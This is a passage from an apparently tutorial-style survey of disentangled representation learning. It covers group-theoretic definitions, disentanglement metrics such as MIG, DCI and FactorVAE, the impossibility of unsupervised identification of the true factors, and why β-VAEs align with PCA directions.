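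Other decompositions are less desirable, as the four objects from the first section show (red or blue, square or circle). The product code, whose two numbers are colour and colour times shape, is entangled with respect to colour and shape. But it is disentangled with respect to another decomposition of the same group, in which the two basic changes are "swap the shape" and "swap both colour and shape". Swapping the shape changes the sign of only the second number. Swapping both changes the sign of only the first, so a red square, (1, 1), becomes a blue circle, (−1, 1).

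Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group may split in ways that mix colour and position. They assume that the world has a "natural" decomposition and leave finding it to future work, though they suggest that an agent could discover it by acting. Gravity, for instance, distinguishes vertical movement from horizontal. They also cite a proof by Locatello and colleagues that learning disentangled codes without labels is impossible unless the model or the data supplies some bias. Acting in the world could provide that bias.

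Higgins et al. mistakenly suggest that for N = 4 each circle might split further, into two smaller subgroups. It takes four steps right to return to the start, but in a product of two groups of two elements each, making any change twice returns to the start. A circle of six steps does split, into a group of two and a group of three.

The definition is harder to apply to shape. In the grid world, the object's identity stays the same under every change, so it is not a factor. We could make shape a factor in dSprites by inventing a change that turns hearts into ovals, ovals into squares and squares back into hearts. But any other order would work equally well, and ordinary objects don't change in this way. The mathematics works once someone has chosen the changes, as it did for squares and circles, but it doesn't determine which changes to choose.

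### Learning from moves instead of still images

The definition also affects what kind of data a network needs. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that still images are not enough. Imagined worlds can differ in what the "next hue" move does, with one taking an object from red to green to blue and back to red, and another taking it from red to blue to green and back to red. Both worlds can produce the same set of images, but a code and action that are equivariant for one are not equivariant for the other. To distinguish the worlds, a network needs data on transitions, each consisting of an image, the move that followed and the resulting image.

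They tested this on a grid world without colour. CCI-VAE learned x and y from still images, and a second network then learned from transitions how each move changes the code, including the jump at the edges. For the linear version they built Forward-VAE, which learns the code and the moves together. It represents each move as a matrix A and adds a term to the usual VAE loss,

$$(A z_t - z_{t+1})^2,$$

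where z_t and z_{t+1} are the codes before and after the move. The learned matrices came very close to ideal rotations.

The researchers built much of the disentanglement into Forward-VAE, however, by allowing horizontal moves to change only the first two numbers of the code and vertical moves only the last two. When they removed this restriction and let the network learn full matrices, the code was linear but no longer disentangled. They also trained a classifier to predict which move had occurred from the codes before and after it. Disentangled codes helped modestly when the classifier was small or the data scarce, but with a large enough classifier and enough data, accuracy reached 100 per cent with every code.

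Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also claim that a linear code with one number per circle must be constant. This is slightly too strong, because the code can alternate between 1 and −1 when N is even. One number per circle still can't linearly encode more than two distinct positions.

Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, removed the need to specify the parts in advance. Their network encodes one image, applies a matrix for each of the next few moves and decodes the result after every move. Training reduces the difference between these predictions and the real images. Each matrix is a product of rotations, one for every pair of dimensions in the code. To encourage disentanglement, they penalise the sum of the squares of all the rotation angles in a move's matrix except the largest. This penalty is zero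 when a move rotates the code in a single plane.

On a 10 by 10 grid with wrap-around edges, each move up or down rotated the code by 36 degrees, a tenth of a circle, in one plane, and each move left or right rotated it by the same angle in another. Without the penalty, the network still learned the structure of the grid, but each move mixed all four dimensions of the code.

They then replaced the pictures with lists of 100 numbers, in which a single 1 marked the ball's cell. Pictures of the ball in neighbouring cells overlap, which gives a VAE some information about which cells are close together. The lists don't contain this information. The two VAEs trained on them found no structure, while the new method still recovered both circles.

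A third test used a teapot that could turn about three axes in front of a background with five colours. The network put all the rotations in one three-dimensional subspace and the colours in a separate two-dimensional one, as expected from the argument about the arrow. The data had no labels showing which of the eight moves were rotations.

Disentangled codes also gave better long-range predictions. On a 5 by 5 grid, errors grew fastest in a model that decoded and re-encoded an image at every step. They grew more slowly with rotation matrices, and slowest with the penalty.

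These worlds were small and fully symmetric, and the number of rotations in each matrix grows with the square of the code's dimension. The decomposition the method finds also depends on the agent's available moves, because the penalty favours codes in which each move is simple. If one button both moved the ball and changed its hue, and another changed only the hue, the penalty would favour a code built around those two buttons.

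More recent methods vary in how much someone must specify in advance. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) adds a penalty when an action changes coordinates it should leave unchanged, but someone has to list those coordinates first. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) learns which parts of the code a transformation should change. According to *LieAugmenter* (2025), the method in *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) learns an equivariant code from pairs of examples before and after a transformation, using an encoder but no decoder.

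### Constant codes, symmetric shapes and hidden objects

An encoder that gives every image the same code meets all three conditions, even though the code is useless. Every change to the world can be matched by leaving the code as it is, so the code is equivariant and no subgroup affects another's part. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that such a code meets even the linear definition, for every decomposition. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) point out the same problem in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* and offer two fixes. One requires different changes to the world to have different effects on the code. The other requires that the factors can be recovered from the code, which is usually what people have in mind.

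Symmetric images cause a deeper problem. In *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) consider images of three pixels in a row that can shift sideways with wrap-around. Most images have three shifted versions, so the position part of the code needs three values. An all-black image has only one version, because shifting it changes nothing. It would need all three position values at once, but an encoder can give it only one.

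Nearly symmetric images are also difficult. If an equilateral triangle has a tiny mark on one corner, turning it 120 degrees barely changes the picture, but the rotation part of the code has to change clearly. The encoder's output would have to jump between two nearly identical images, and neural networks usually compute continuous functions. Bouchacourt and colleagues proved that no continuous encoder can separate a finite group of transformations into its own subspace across all possible images.

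Their experiments are consistent with this. A VAE, a β-VAE and CCI-VAE mostly managed to separate rotation when every image was a handwritten 4. The models failed when the images included all ten digits, and the effect of rotation was not confined to any small subspace. An autoencoder that was given the angle and forced to store rotation in two dimensions also failed on some digits. With 2,000 different shapes, it often redrew the input as a different, stereotyped shape.

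The theorem covers every possible image, but the 2018 definition only has to hold for the states of a chosen world. This makes the theorem less damaging to the grid world, where every move produces a visibly different picture. But even an ordinary dataset such as dSprites can cause problems, because its squares look the same after a quarter turn.

Bouchacourt and colleagues therefore propose dropping the third condition. Their definition gives each factor its own operation on the code, but lets that operation change the entire code. It also allows for factors whose operations do not commute. However, it doesn't require any part of the code to belong to a single factor, so we can no longer change colour by overwriting the colour part.

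Occlusion breaks the second condition. Suppose a ball is hidden behind a box and could be either red or blue. Both states give the same image and so the same code. Moving the box aside reveals a different image in each case, but the matching change to the code can't turn the same code into two different ones. Higgins and colleagues reply that an agent can often resolve this by looking from another angle. This option isn't available to a network that receives only a single photograph.

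### Changes that cannot be undone

Every change in a group must have an inverse, and many real changes don't. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of an agent that eats an item it has collected. Wrap-around edges avoid this problem for movement. Without them, a step to the right at the right-hand edge would have no effect, so a step to the left would not undo it. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) objects that such edges exist only in synthetic worlds such as games. It replaces groups with monoids, which follow the same rules except that changes don't need inverses.

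Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, show that a small change to an environment can stop the effects of an agent's actions from forming a group. In a 2 by 2 grid with wrap-around edges, every sequence of moves has one of four effects: nothing, a horizontal move, a vertical move or both. Adding a wall between two of the cells, so that walking into it has no effect, raises the number of distinct effects from 4 to 26. The agent can still get back from anywhere, but the way back depends on where it started. A step right normally undoes a step left, but if the wall blocked the step left, the step right takes the agent to a new cell. The paper extends both equivariance and disentanglement to environments like this one, but it is theoretical and trains no network.

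Other papers still use groups but change the requirements. *Multiple Invertible and Partial-Equivariant Function for Latent Vector Transformation to Enhance Disentanglement* (2025) uses functions that are equivariant for only some of the changes in a group. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) generalises the 2018 definition more abstractly, using a standard way of splitting a space according to how its parts transform.

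Tying factors to actions doesn't guarantee that a disentangled code exists, even when the definition doesn't use groups. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) assigns parts of the code to the experiments whose results they predict, and gives an example in which this fails. Three experiments on a charged particle measure its weight, which depends on the mass m, its acceleration in an electric field, which depends on the ratio q/m, and its charge q. A disentangled code would need a separate number for each experiment, and each number would have to vary independently. No code can do this, because q is the product of m and q/m, so any two of the numbers determine the third.

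## How is disentanglement measured?

Trained networks rarely meet a definition of disentanglement exactly, so researchers also need a score for how close a code comes. The 2017 β-VAE paper introduced a score along with its network. The 2018 paper gave only a definition, and other researchers later built a score for it.

### The β-VAE metric

The score from the β-VAE paper measures whether a simple classifier can tell, from the codes alone, which factor two images have in common. The procedure of Higgins and colleagues has five steps:

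1. Pick one factor at random, such as size.
2. Generate two images with the same size and random values for every other factor.
3. Encode both images, using each unit's mean μ, and take the absolute difference between the two codes, unit by unit.
4. Repeat this for many pairs that share a size, and average the differences. The result is one list of numbers with the label "size".
5. Build many such lists for all the factors, train a linear classifier to predict the labels, and report its accuracy on new lists.

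Suppose a code has three units, which store horizontal position, vertical position and size on a scale from 0 to 1. Here are two pairs of images that share a size:

| Pair | First code | Second code | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.8, 0) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.3, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.7, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.4, 0) |

The average is (0.4, 0.6, 0), and the zero in third place identifies size as the shared factor. Over many pairs that share a size, the average approaches (0.33, 0.33, 0). For pairs that share a horizontal position, it approaches (0, 0.33, 0.33), so the classifier can easily tell the factors apart. Higgins and colleagues kept the classifier linear so that it couldn't disentangle the factors itself.

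They reported these scores on dSprites:

| Code | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100 |
| DC-IGN (partly supervised) | 99.3 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 84.9 |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 |
| Plain VAE | 61.58 |
| Raw pixels | 45.75 |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14 |

The β-VAE scored as well as a method that had information about the true factors. PCA scored 23 points higher than the plain VAE, which is puzzling because PCA describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns that cover the whole picture, and these patterns do not generally line up with the true factors.

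One likely reason is that the classifier doesn't need a separate unit for each factor. It only needs each factor to leave a recognisable pattern in the averages. Take a code whose three units are

$$\frac{h+v}{2}, \qquad \frac{v+s}{2}, \qquad \frac{s+h}{2},$$

where h and v are the two positions and s is the size. Every unit mixes two factors. For pairs that share h, the first and third units each have only one factor left to vary, while the second has two. The averages approach (0.17, 0.23, 0.17). For pairs that share v, the third number is the largest, and for pairs that share s, the first. A linear classifier that looks for the largest number is always right, so this entangled code gets full marks.

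*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) tested codes of this kind, and the β-VAE metric gave them a perfect score. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) built a similar code, in which each unit copies one of two factors at random, and it scored 99.67 per cent. A high score on this metric is therefore weak evidence of disentanglement, although the traversals in the 2017 paper also favoured the β-VAE over the plain VAE.

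### A missing factor and a majority vote

Kim and Mnih showed that a code can get a perfect score even if it leaves out a factor. Suppose a code has two units, for horizontal and vertical position, and no unit for size. The average differences approach (0, 0.33) for pairs that share a horizontal position, (0.33, 0) for pairs that share a vertical position, and (0.33, 0.33) for pairs that share a size, so the classifier learns to identify size by two large numbers. A β-VAE trained on dSprites had units for the two positions and size but none for rotation, and still scored 100 per cent. Kim and Mnih also found that the score kept rising as the classifier trained for longer.

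Their replacement, usually called the FactorVAE metric, has no classifier to tune. It takes a batch of images that all have the same value for one factor and finds the unit that varies least across the batch, after dividing each unit by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. Each batch gives one vote pairing that unit with the shared factor, such as "unit 3, size". The metric then assigns each unit to the factor with the most votes for it, and the score is the share of batches whose shared factor matches the one assigned to their unit.

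The code without size is tested on 100 batches for each of the three factors. Unit 1 varies less than unit 2 in the 100 batches with a fixed horizontal position, and unit 2 varies less in the 100 with a fixed vertical position. In the batches with a fixed size, each unit varies less about 50 times, because neither encodes size. The majority vote assigns unit 1 to horizontal position and unit 2 to vertical position, so it gets all 100 size batches wrong and the score is 67 per cent.

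The two metrics agreed only moderately in Kim and Mnih's experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.44. The new one can also give full marks to an entangled code, as an example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues shows. Each of its units is a weighted sum of three independent factors:

| Unit | Weight of factor 1 | Weight of factor 2 | Weight of factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
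| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Holding factor 1 constant removes 38 per cent of the variance of unit 1 but only 24 per cent of the variance of the other two. Unit 1 therefore varies least and gets the vote for factor 1, although it keeps 62 per cent of its variance. Units 2 and 3 get the votes for factors 2 and 3 in the same way. The score is 1 because the metric checks only which unit varies least, not how much that unit still varies.

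### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

A single score can also hide the fact that researchers want several different things from a code. Carbonneau and colleagues distinguish three:

- **Modularity:** each part of the code responds to only one factor.
- **Compactness:** each factor takes up as little of the code as possible, ideally a single unit.
- **Explicitness:** the code contains enough information to recover the value of every factor.

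A code can have one of these properties without the others. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give the example of rectangles with length x and width y. The code (x, x², y, y³) is modular, because no unit mixes length and width, but it isn't compact. A code with one unit is compact, but that unit may mix both factors.

Researchers disagree about whether compactness is desirable. Requiring one unit per factor would penalise the sensible two-unit code for rotation that the β-VAE learned on dSprites. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that modularity matters more in practice. The lighting in a picture, for example, has a position, colour, shape and intensity, and the code only needs to keep them all in one known part. The 2018 definition requires modularity but not compactness. It doesn't require explicitness either, which is why a constant code can satisfy it.

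### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues used the mutual information between single units and single factors to define the mutual information gap, or MIG. For each factor, they find the unit that reveals the most about it and the unit that reveals the second most. The score is the average difference between the two:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{first}};v_k)-I(z_{\text{second}};v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

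Here K is the number of factors, v_k is the kth factor, I is that factor's mutual information with a unit, and H is the total uncertainty about the factor. Dividing by H keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The four coloured shapes from the first section illustrate what the gap measures. If they are equally common, colour and shape each carry one bit of information. In the plain code, one unit gives the whole bit about colour and the other gives none of it. In the rotated code, each unit gives half a bit about colour and half a bit about shape. In the product code, the first unit gives the colour, but the units give information about shape only when combined.

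| Code | Gap for colour | Gap for shape | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

MIG puts the rotated code last, although that code keeps colour and shape in separate directions. The product code has no direction for shape but still scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues wanted MIG to penalise rotated codes, which they regard as entangled. On the looser definition, where each factor needs only its own subspace, the rotated code should rank above the product code.

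MIG measures compactness more directly than it measures modularity. It also requires an estimate of mutual information, and that estimate depends on how finely we divide the values. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, for instance, encodes 10,000 images and sorts each unit's values into 20 bins.

### SAP and DCI

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, introduced the separated attribute predictability score, or SAP. It also takes a gap, but between how well the best and second-best units predict each factor:

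$$\text{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(S_{\text{first},k}-S_{\text{second},k}\right).$$

For a continuous factor, such as position, S is the share of its variance that a linear prediction from one unit explains. For a categorical factor, such as shape, S is a classifier's accuracy.

SAP is easy to compute because it fits a straight line, but for the same reason it can't capture curved relationships. Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested a code that stores each of two factors in its own unit, raised to the 15th power. This code is modular and compact, and the factors can be fully recovered from it, but its SAP score was only 0.32. They then tested a code that stores each factor in its own unit and adds a third unit that mixes the factors' 25th powers. This code scored 0.98, because a straight line can extract little about either factor from the mixed unit.

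Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed reporting separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) instead of a single score. These correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness.

To compute them, they train one predictor per factor on the whole code and record how much each predictor relies on each unit. Let R_ij be the importance of unit i for predicting factor j. Dividing by the unit's total importance gives its share for each factor, P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik. The disentanglement of unit i is

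$$D_i = 1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

A unit that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a unit that matters equally for all factors scores 0. With two factors, a unit whose importance is 90 per cent for colour and 10 per cent for shape scores 0.53. The overall score is the average of the unit scores, weighted by each unit's importance, so unused units do not affect it.

Completeness uses the same formula to measure how each factor's importance is spread over the units. Informativeness is the prediction error, so lower is better.

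Eastwood and Williams tested this on pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. Their predictors were lasso, a linear method that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curved relationships.

| Code | Disentanglement (lasso) | Disentanglement (forest) | Completeness (forest) | Error (forest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
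| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Plain VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE, β = 6 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

PCA came last on every measure, though it had ranked above InfoGAN and the plain VAE on the 2017 metric. The β-VAE also no longer had its large lead over the plain VAE. The change of metric can't account for all of this, because the images and network designs were different too, but the 2017 ranking doesn't hold in general.

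DCI also fails in some cases. Sepliarskaia and colleagues imagine 11 factors and 11 units, where 80 per cent of each unit's importance is for its own factor and 2 per cent is for each of the other ten. The disentanglement score is only 0.6, because the ten small shares add up. In another example, one unit captures the first of two factors perfectly, while the second factor is barely represented anywhere. The score is still 0.957, because the other unit gets almost no weight.

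### One code, two opposite scores

Suppose a network stores each property of our four objects twice, so that the code is (colour, colour, shape, shape). A red square is (1, 1, 1, 1) and a blue square is (−1, −1, 1, 1).

This code has a MIG of 0. The two units most informative about colour carry the same one bit, so the gap between them is zero, and the same is true of shape. Its DCI disentanglement score is 1, because no unit helps to predict more than one factor.

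Both scores are correct, but they measure different properties. MIG measures whether each factor has a single informative unit, while DCI's disentanglement score measures whether each unit encodes a single factor. DCI's completeness score does reflect the duplication, and is 0.5 if the predictor relies equally on both copies.

Carbonneau and colleagues obtained this pattern with four factors, each stored twice. MIG and SAP were both 0, and the disentanglement score was 1. The completeness score was about 0.7 with a random forest as the predictor but 1 with lasso, which used only one copy of each factor. With two factors stored four times each, the random forest's completeness score fell to 0.4, while MIG stayed at 0.

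MIG and DCI disagree in the same way when the factors are angles, even with no wasted units. When each angle was stored as a sine and a cosine, MIG was again 0, while DCI's disentanglement score, computed with a random forest, was 1. MIG is therefore unsuitable for testing whether a representation meets the 2018 definition.

### A score for the 2018 definition

*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues, 2022) introduced a score for the linear version of the 2018 definition, in which every change to the world multiplies the code by a matrix. Suppose every image is a known transformation of one starting image. If the code is equivariant, undoing each image's transformation in the code should always give the code of the starting image. The score measures how widely the results are scattered.

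If image x_n comes from transformation g_n, h is the encoder and ρ(g_n) is the matching matrix, the simplest form is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\|\rho(g_n)^{-1}h(x_n)-M\right\|^2,$$

where M is the average of all the codes after undoing the transformations. Zero is the best score. The full definition uses whichever disentangled set of matrices gives the lowest result, along with a measure of distance suited to the code.

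In the grid world with four horizontal positions, the circular code turns 90 degrees with every step. CCI-VAE's code puts the positions on a straight line, and we can centre them at zero and space them 1 apart.

| Position | Circular code | Circular code, steps undone | Straight code | Straight code, steps undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
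| 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) |

The circular code always returns to (1, 0), so its score is 0. The straight code ends at four different points, with an average squared distance of 0.75 from their centre. MIG ranks the two codes in the opposite order. Each unit in the circular code carries 1.5 of the 2 bits about position, so the gap is 0. The straight code stores both bits in one unit, which gives it a gap of 1.

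When there are several factors, Tonnaer and colleagues handle them one at a time. For each factor, they subtract an average from each code so that only the variation due to that factor remains, and use PCA to find the plane that contains most of it. They then try different whole-number rotation speeds and keep the one with the least scatter. Because the plane can have any orientation, the code's axes do not have to line up with the factors.

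Most of the common VAE-based methods tested did not learn codes of this linear kind. Methods designed to learn such codes scored much better, even with information about the transformations for only some of the images. The practical version of the score handles only rotations in a plane, although it could in principle be extended. Computing it requires knowing the transformation behind every test image.

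### Disagreements between metrics

The choice of metric can change which network looks best. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs on each of two standard datasets, with six values of β and six code sizes, and ranked them by each metric. Many of the rankings agreed only weakly, and some were nearly the reverse of others. Locatello and colleagues had already found such disagreements in a much larger comparison.

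*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) scored invented codes instead, so that training could not affect the result. A rotated code, which had lost no information, got 0.96 on the β-VAE metric, 0.34 on the FactorVAE metric, 0.17 on MIG and 0.40 on DCI's disentanglement score. A random code scored about a third on the first two metrics, so the rotated code did barely better than noise on the FactorVAE metric.

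Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best general choice, with scores reported separately for each property and each factor. But it was the slowest metric they tested and needs careful tuning and plenty of data. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) likewise warns that a predictor trained on too few examples can overfit and exaggerate how much information the code contains.

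### The need for known factors

All of these metrics compare the code with known factors. The β-VAE and FactorVAE metrics also need sets of images that share the value of one factor while the others vary. Such sets are easy to get from dSprites, where a program drew every combination of factors, but rarely possible to get from photographs. Kim and Mnih had no list of true factors for their face and chair datasets, so they could only inspect traversals.

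Disentanglement is harder to measure in large pretrained models because nobody has a complete list of the factors behind their training data, and there may be several reasonable lists. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit. Physical laws link its temperature, resistance, current and voltage so that only two of them can vary freely. A network that stores only temperature and current has therefore lost no information. DCI can allow for a missing factor that follows from one other factor, as resistance follows from temperature. But it wrongly penalises a code for leaving out a factor such as voltage, which depends on current and resistance together.

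Joshi and colleagues tested metrics on synthetic codes with known properties. One metric, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each factor with a different unit and averages the correlations across pairs. When the factors were strongly correlated, an entangled code scored as high as 0.97. A code that kept only one of ten factors got a perfect score, because MCC counted only the pairs it could form.

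The DCI disentanglement score can be too high for codes with many more units than factors. For a code that mixed the factors linearly, the score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of units grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, even though the factors were still mixed. This matters for transformers, whose vectors usually have far more dimensions than the few factors in a test.

With many units and few labelled examples, some units will also match a factor by chance. In one test with half as many units as examples, MCC gave pure noise a score of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues warn that studies of language models often have even fewer examples per unit, such as a few hundred for a Llama model with 4,096 numbers per vector. But the number of examples matters more than this ratio suggests. Their formula says that the score for noise grows roughly as

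$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

for m units and n examples. With 4,096 units and 500 examples, this is about 0.18, which is misleading but far below 0.83. They recommend always reporting the score of a random code alongside the real one.

The accuracy of a linear prediction on held-out examples was the most reliable measure in these tests and stayed near zero for noise. But it gives the plain and rotated codes the same score, so it shows that the factors can be recovered but not whether they have separate units. Eastwood and Williams noted in 2018 that if the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, their disentanglement and completeness scores are no longer valid, although informativeness still is. A transformer's design also gives its residual stream no preferred orientation, so scores based on single units suit it poorly.

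The Linear Disentanglement Score in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) extends SAP and avoids training extra predictors, but it still needs labelled factors. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) introduces a score that does not need the true factors. It summarises how separately the units relate to the data's features. The paper calls it a proxy because separate units may not match real causes.

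Another option is to test how changes to the code affect the output, instead of examining how the code is arranged. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) uses codes that spread each factor over many numbers, which makes unit-by-unit metrics unsuitable. It therefore changes one factor's part of the code, decodes the result, and uses classifiers to check which properties of the picture changed. This requires labels to train the classifiers, but each factor doesn't need its own unit. Researchers can run the same test on a transformer by intervening on its representations and checking how its output changes.

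## Can a network find the true factors from unlabelled images alone?

Every standard metric of disentanglement needs a list of the true factors, but the β-VAE learns from images alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that the true factors cannot be identified from images alone. Different sets of factors can produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so any method that finds the true ones must rely on assumptions that happen to suit the data.

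### Two programs that draw the same pictures

Suppose a program draws white circles that vary in horizontal position h and size s. For each picture, it picks both numbers independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, so 0 means an average position or size. The probability density of a pair is

$$p(h,s)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(h^2+s^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the pair's distance from the origin. Rotating the plane leaves this distance unchanged, so the cloud of points has the same distribution at any angle. After a turn of 45 degrees, the coordinates are

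$$u=\frac{h+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v=\frac{s-h}{\sqrt2},$$

and they are again independent standard Gaussians.

A second program could pick u and v at random, compute h and s from them, and draw the circle. It would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, but its factors are u and v. Raising u makes the circle larger and moves it right, while raising v makes it larger and moves it left. A code that stores h and s in separate units is disentangled for the first program and entangled for the second. A network given only the pictures can't identify which program drew them.

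A rotated code still has a straight direction for each factor, so it remains disentangled under the looser definition that allows any subspace. Other changes remove even those directions. If we rotate each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, the distribution stays the same, but the lines along which only size changes become spirals.

The theorem covers any number of independent factors above one, as long as they have a probability density. There are always infinitely many invertible functions f that leave the distribution of the factors z unchanged and mix them completely:

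$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ at almost every } z.$$

Changing any one of the old factors then changes all of the new ones.

The proof also covers factors that aren't Gaussian, by converting each factor to a Gaussian one, rotating, and converting back. Suppose position and size are uniform between 0 and 1, and a circle has position 0.9 and size 0.5. The matching Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0, the rotation turns them into 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.18. If only the position rises, to 0.95, both new factors change, to 0.88 and 0.12.

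The theorem doesn't apply to the red and blue squares and circles from the first section, because discrete factors have no density. But images alone still can't distinguish the true factors from the product code, because a program that independently picked colour and the product of colour and shape at random would draw the same four pictures equally often.

The result resembles an earlier one from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent signals from mixtures of them, such as several voices from several microphones. Recovery is possible if the mixing is linear and at most one signal is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is generally impossible when the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem for independent factors, and *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) extended the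 construction to correlated ones.

The task may still be possible in practice, because real images have structure that a method could exploit. But the method must favour some explanations over others, and the ones it favours must match how the data arose.

### What 12,600 networks learned

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well existing methods work in practice. They trained 12,600 networks, using six VAE-based methods at six settings each, with 50 random starts per setting, on seven datasets. The methods were the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which pushes the correlations between units towards zero. Four datasets were standard, and the other three were harder versions of dSprites, with random colours, a noisy background or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. All the networks had the same architecture and ten latent units.

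On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the other 41 per cent came from the random start. A lucky run with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues fixed the six settings in advance, so a particular method might have done better with different settings.

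This would matter less if people could recognise the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL divergence, the training objective and the total correlation all failed to identify them reliably. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the setting on a dataset with known factors and reusing it elsewhere. They counted how often a network with the chosen setting did at least as well as one picked at random:

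| | Same dataset | Random dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Random metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The right-hand column applies to someone with a new, unlabelled dataset, and there the chosen setting does little better than chance. Even the 80.7 per cent figure describes the setting rather than an individual run, because the test used a new random start.

Although the metrics are defined differently, all except modularity were correlated with one another, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants and mildly on the other datasets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE metrics behaved alike, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

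Most of these methods add a penalty intended to make the units independent in the noisy codes that the decoder receives, but people normally use the noise-free means as the representation. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy codes less correlated and the means more correlated. Noise can hide a correlation between the means. For example, suppose two units have means with variance 0.1 and covariance 0.09, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The correlation between the means is 0.9, but the correlation between the noisy values is only 0.09.

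Locatello and colleagues asked whether disentangled codes make later learning more efficient. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each code and divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. Their longer paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, reaches the same conclusion. Accuracy itself rose with most of the scores on dSprites and its variants, but this may be because some metrics also give higher scores to codes that contain more information.

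The negative result is narrow, because the only task was predicting the factors themselves and few of the networks were well disentangled. It does show that a benefit many papers had taken for granted still needed evidence.

### Why the β-VAE often lines up anyway

If rotating the factors makes no difference to the images, a β-VAE's units should encode arbitrary mixtures of them. Yet on dSprites the units often match position and size. The pressure towards independent units, which was the usual explanation, can't account for this. The rotated factors u and v are exactly as independent as the original h and s, so something else must favour one angle over another.

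In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) traced the preference to a simplification in the encoder. With two units, the encoder's means and standard deviations describe an oval cloud of possible codes for each image. The oval's long axis must run along one of the units, because a tilted oval would need an extra number for the correlation between them. This restriction is called a diagonal posterior because the covariance matrix is zero off its diagonal. People adopted it mainly to keep the computation simple, which is why the title says "by Accident".

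With a diagonal posterior, the encoder can't output tilted ovals, so some rotations of the code give a worse value of the training objective than others. If the ovals could tilt, we could rotate every oval along with the code and have the decoder undo the rotation, and the objective would stay the same.

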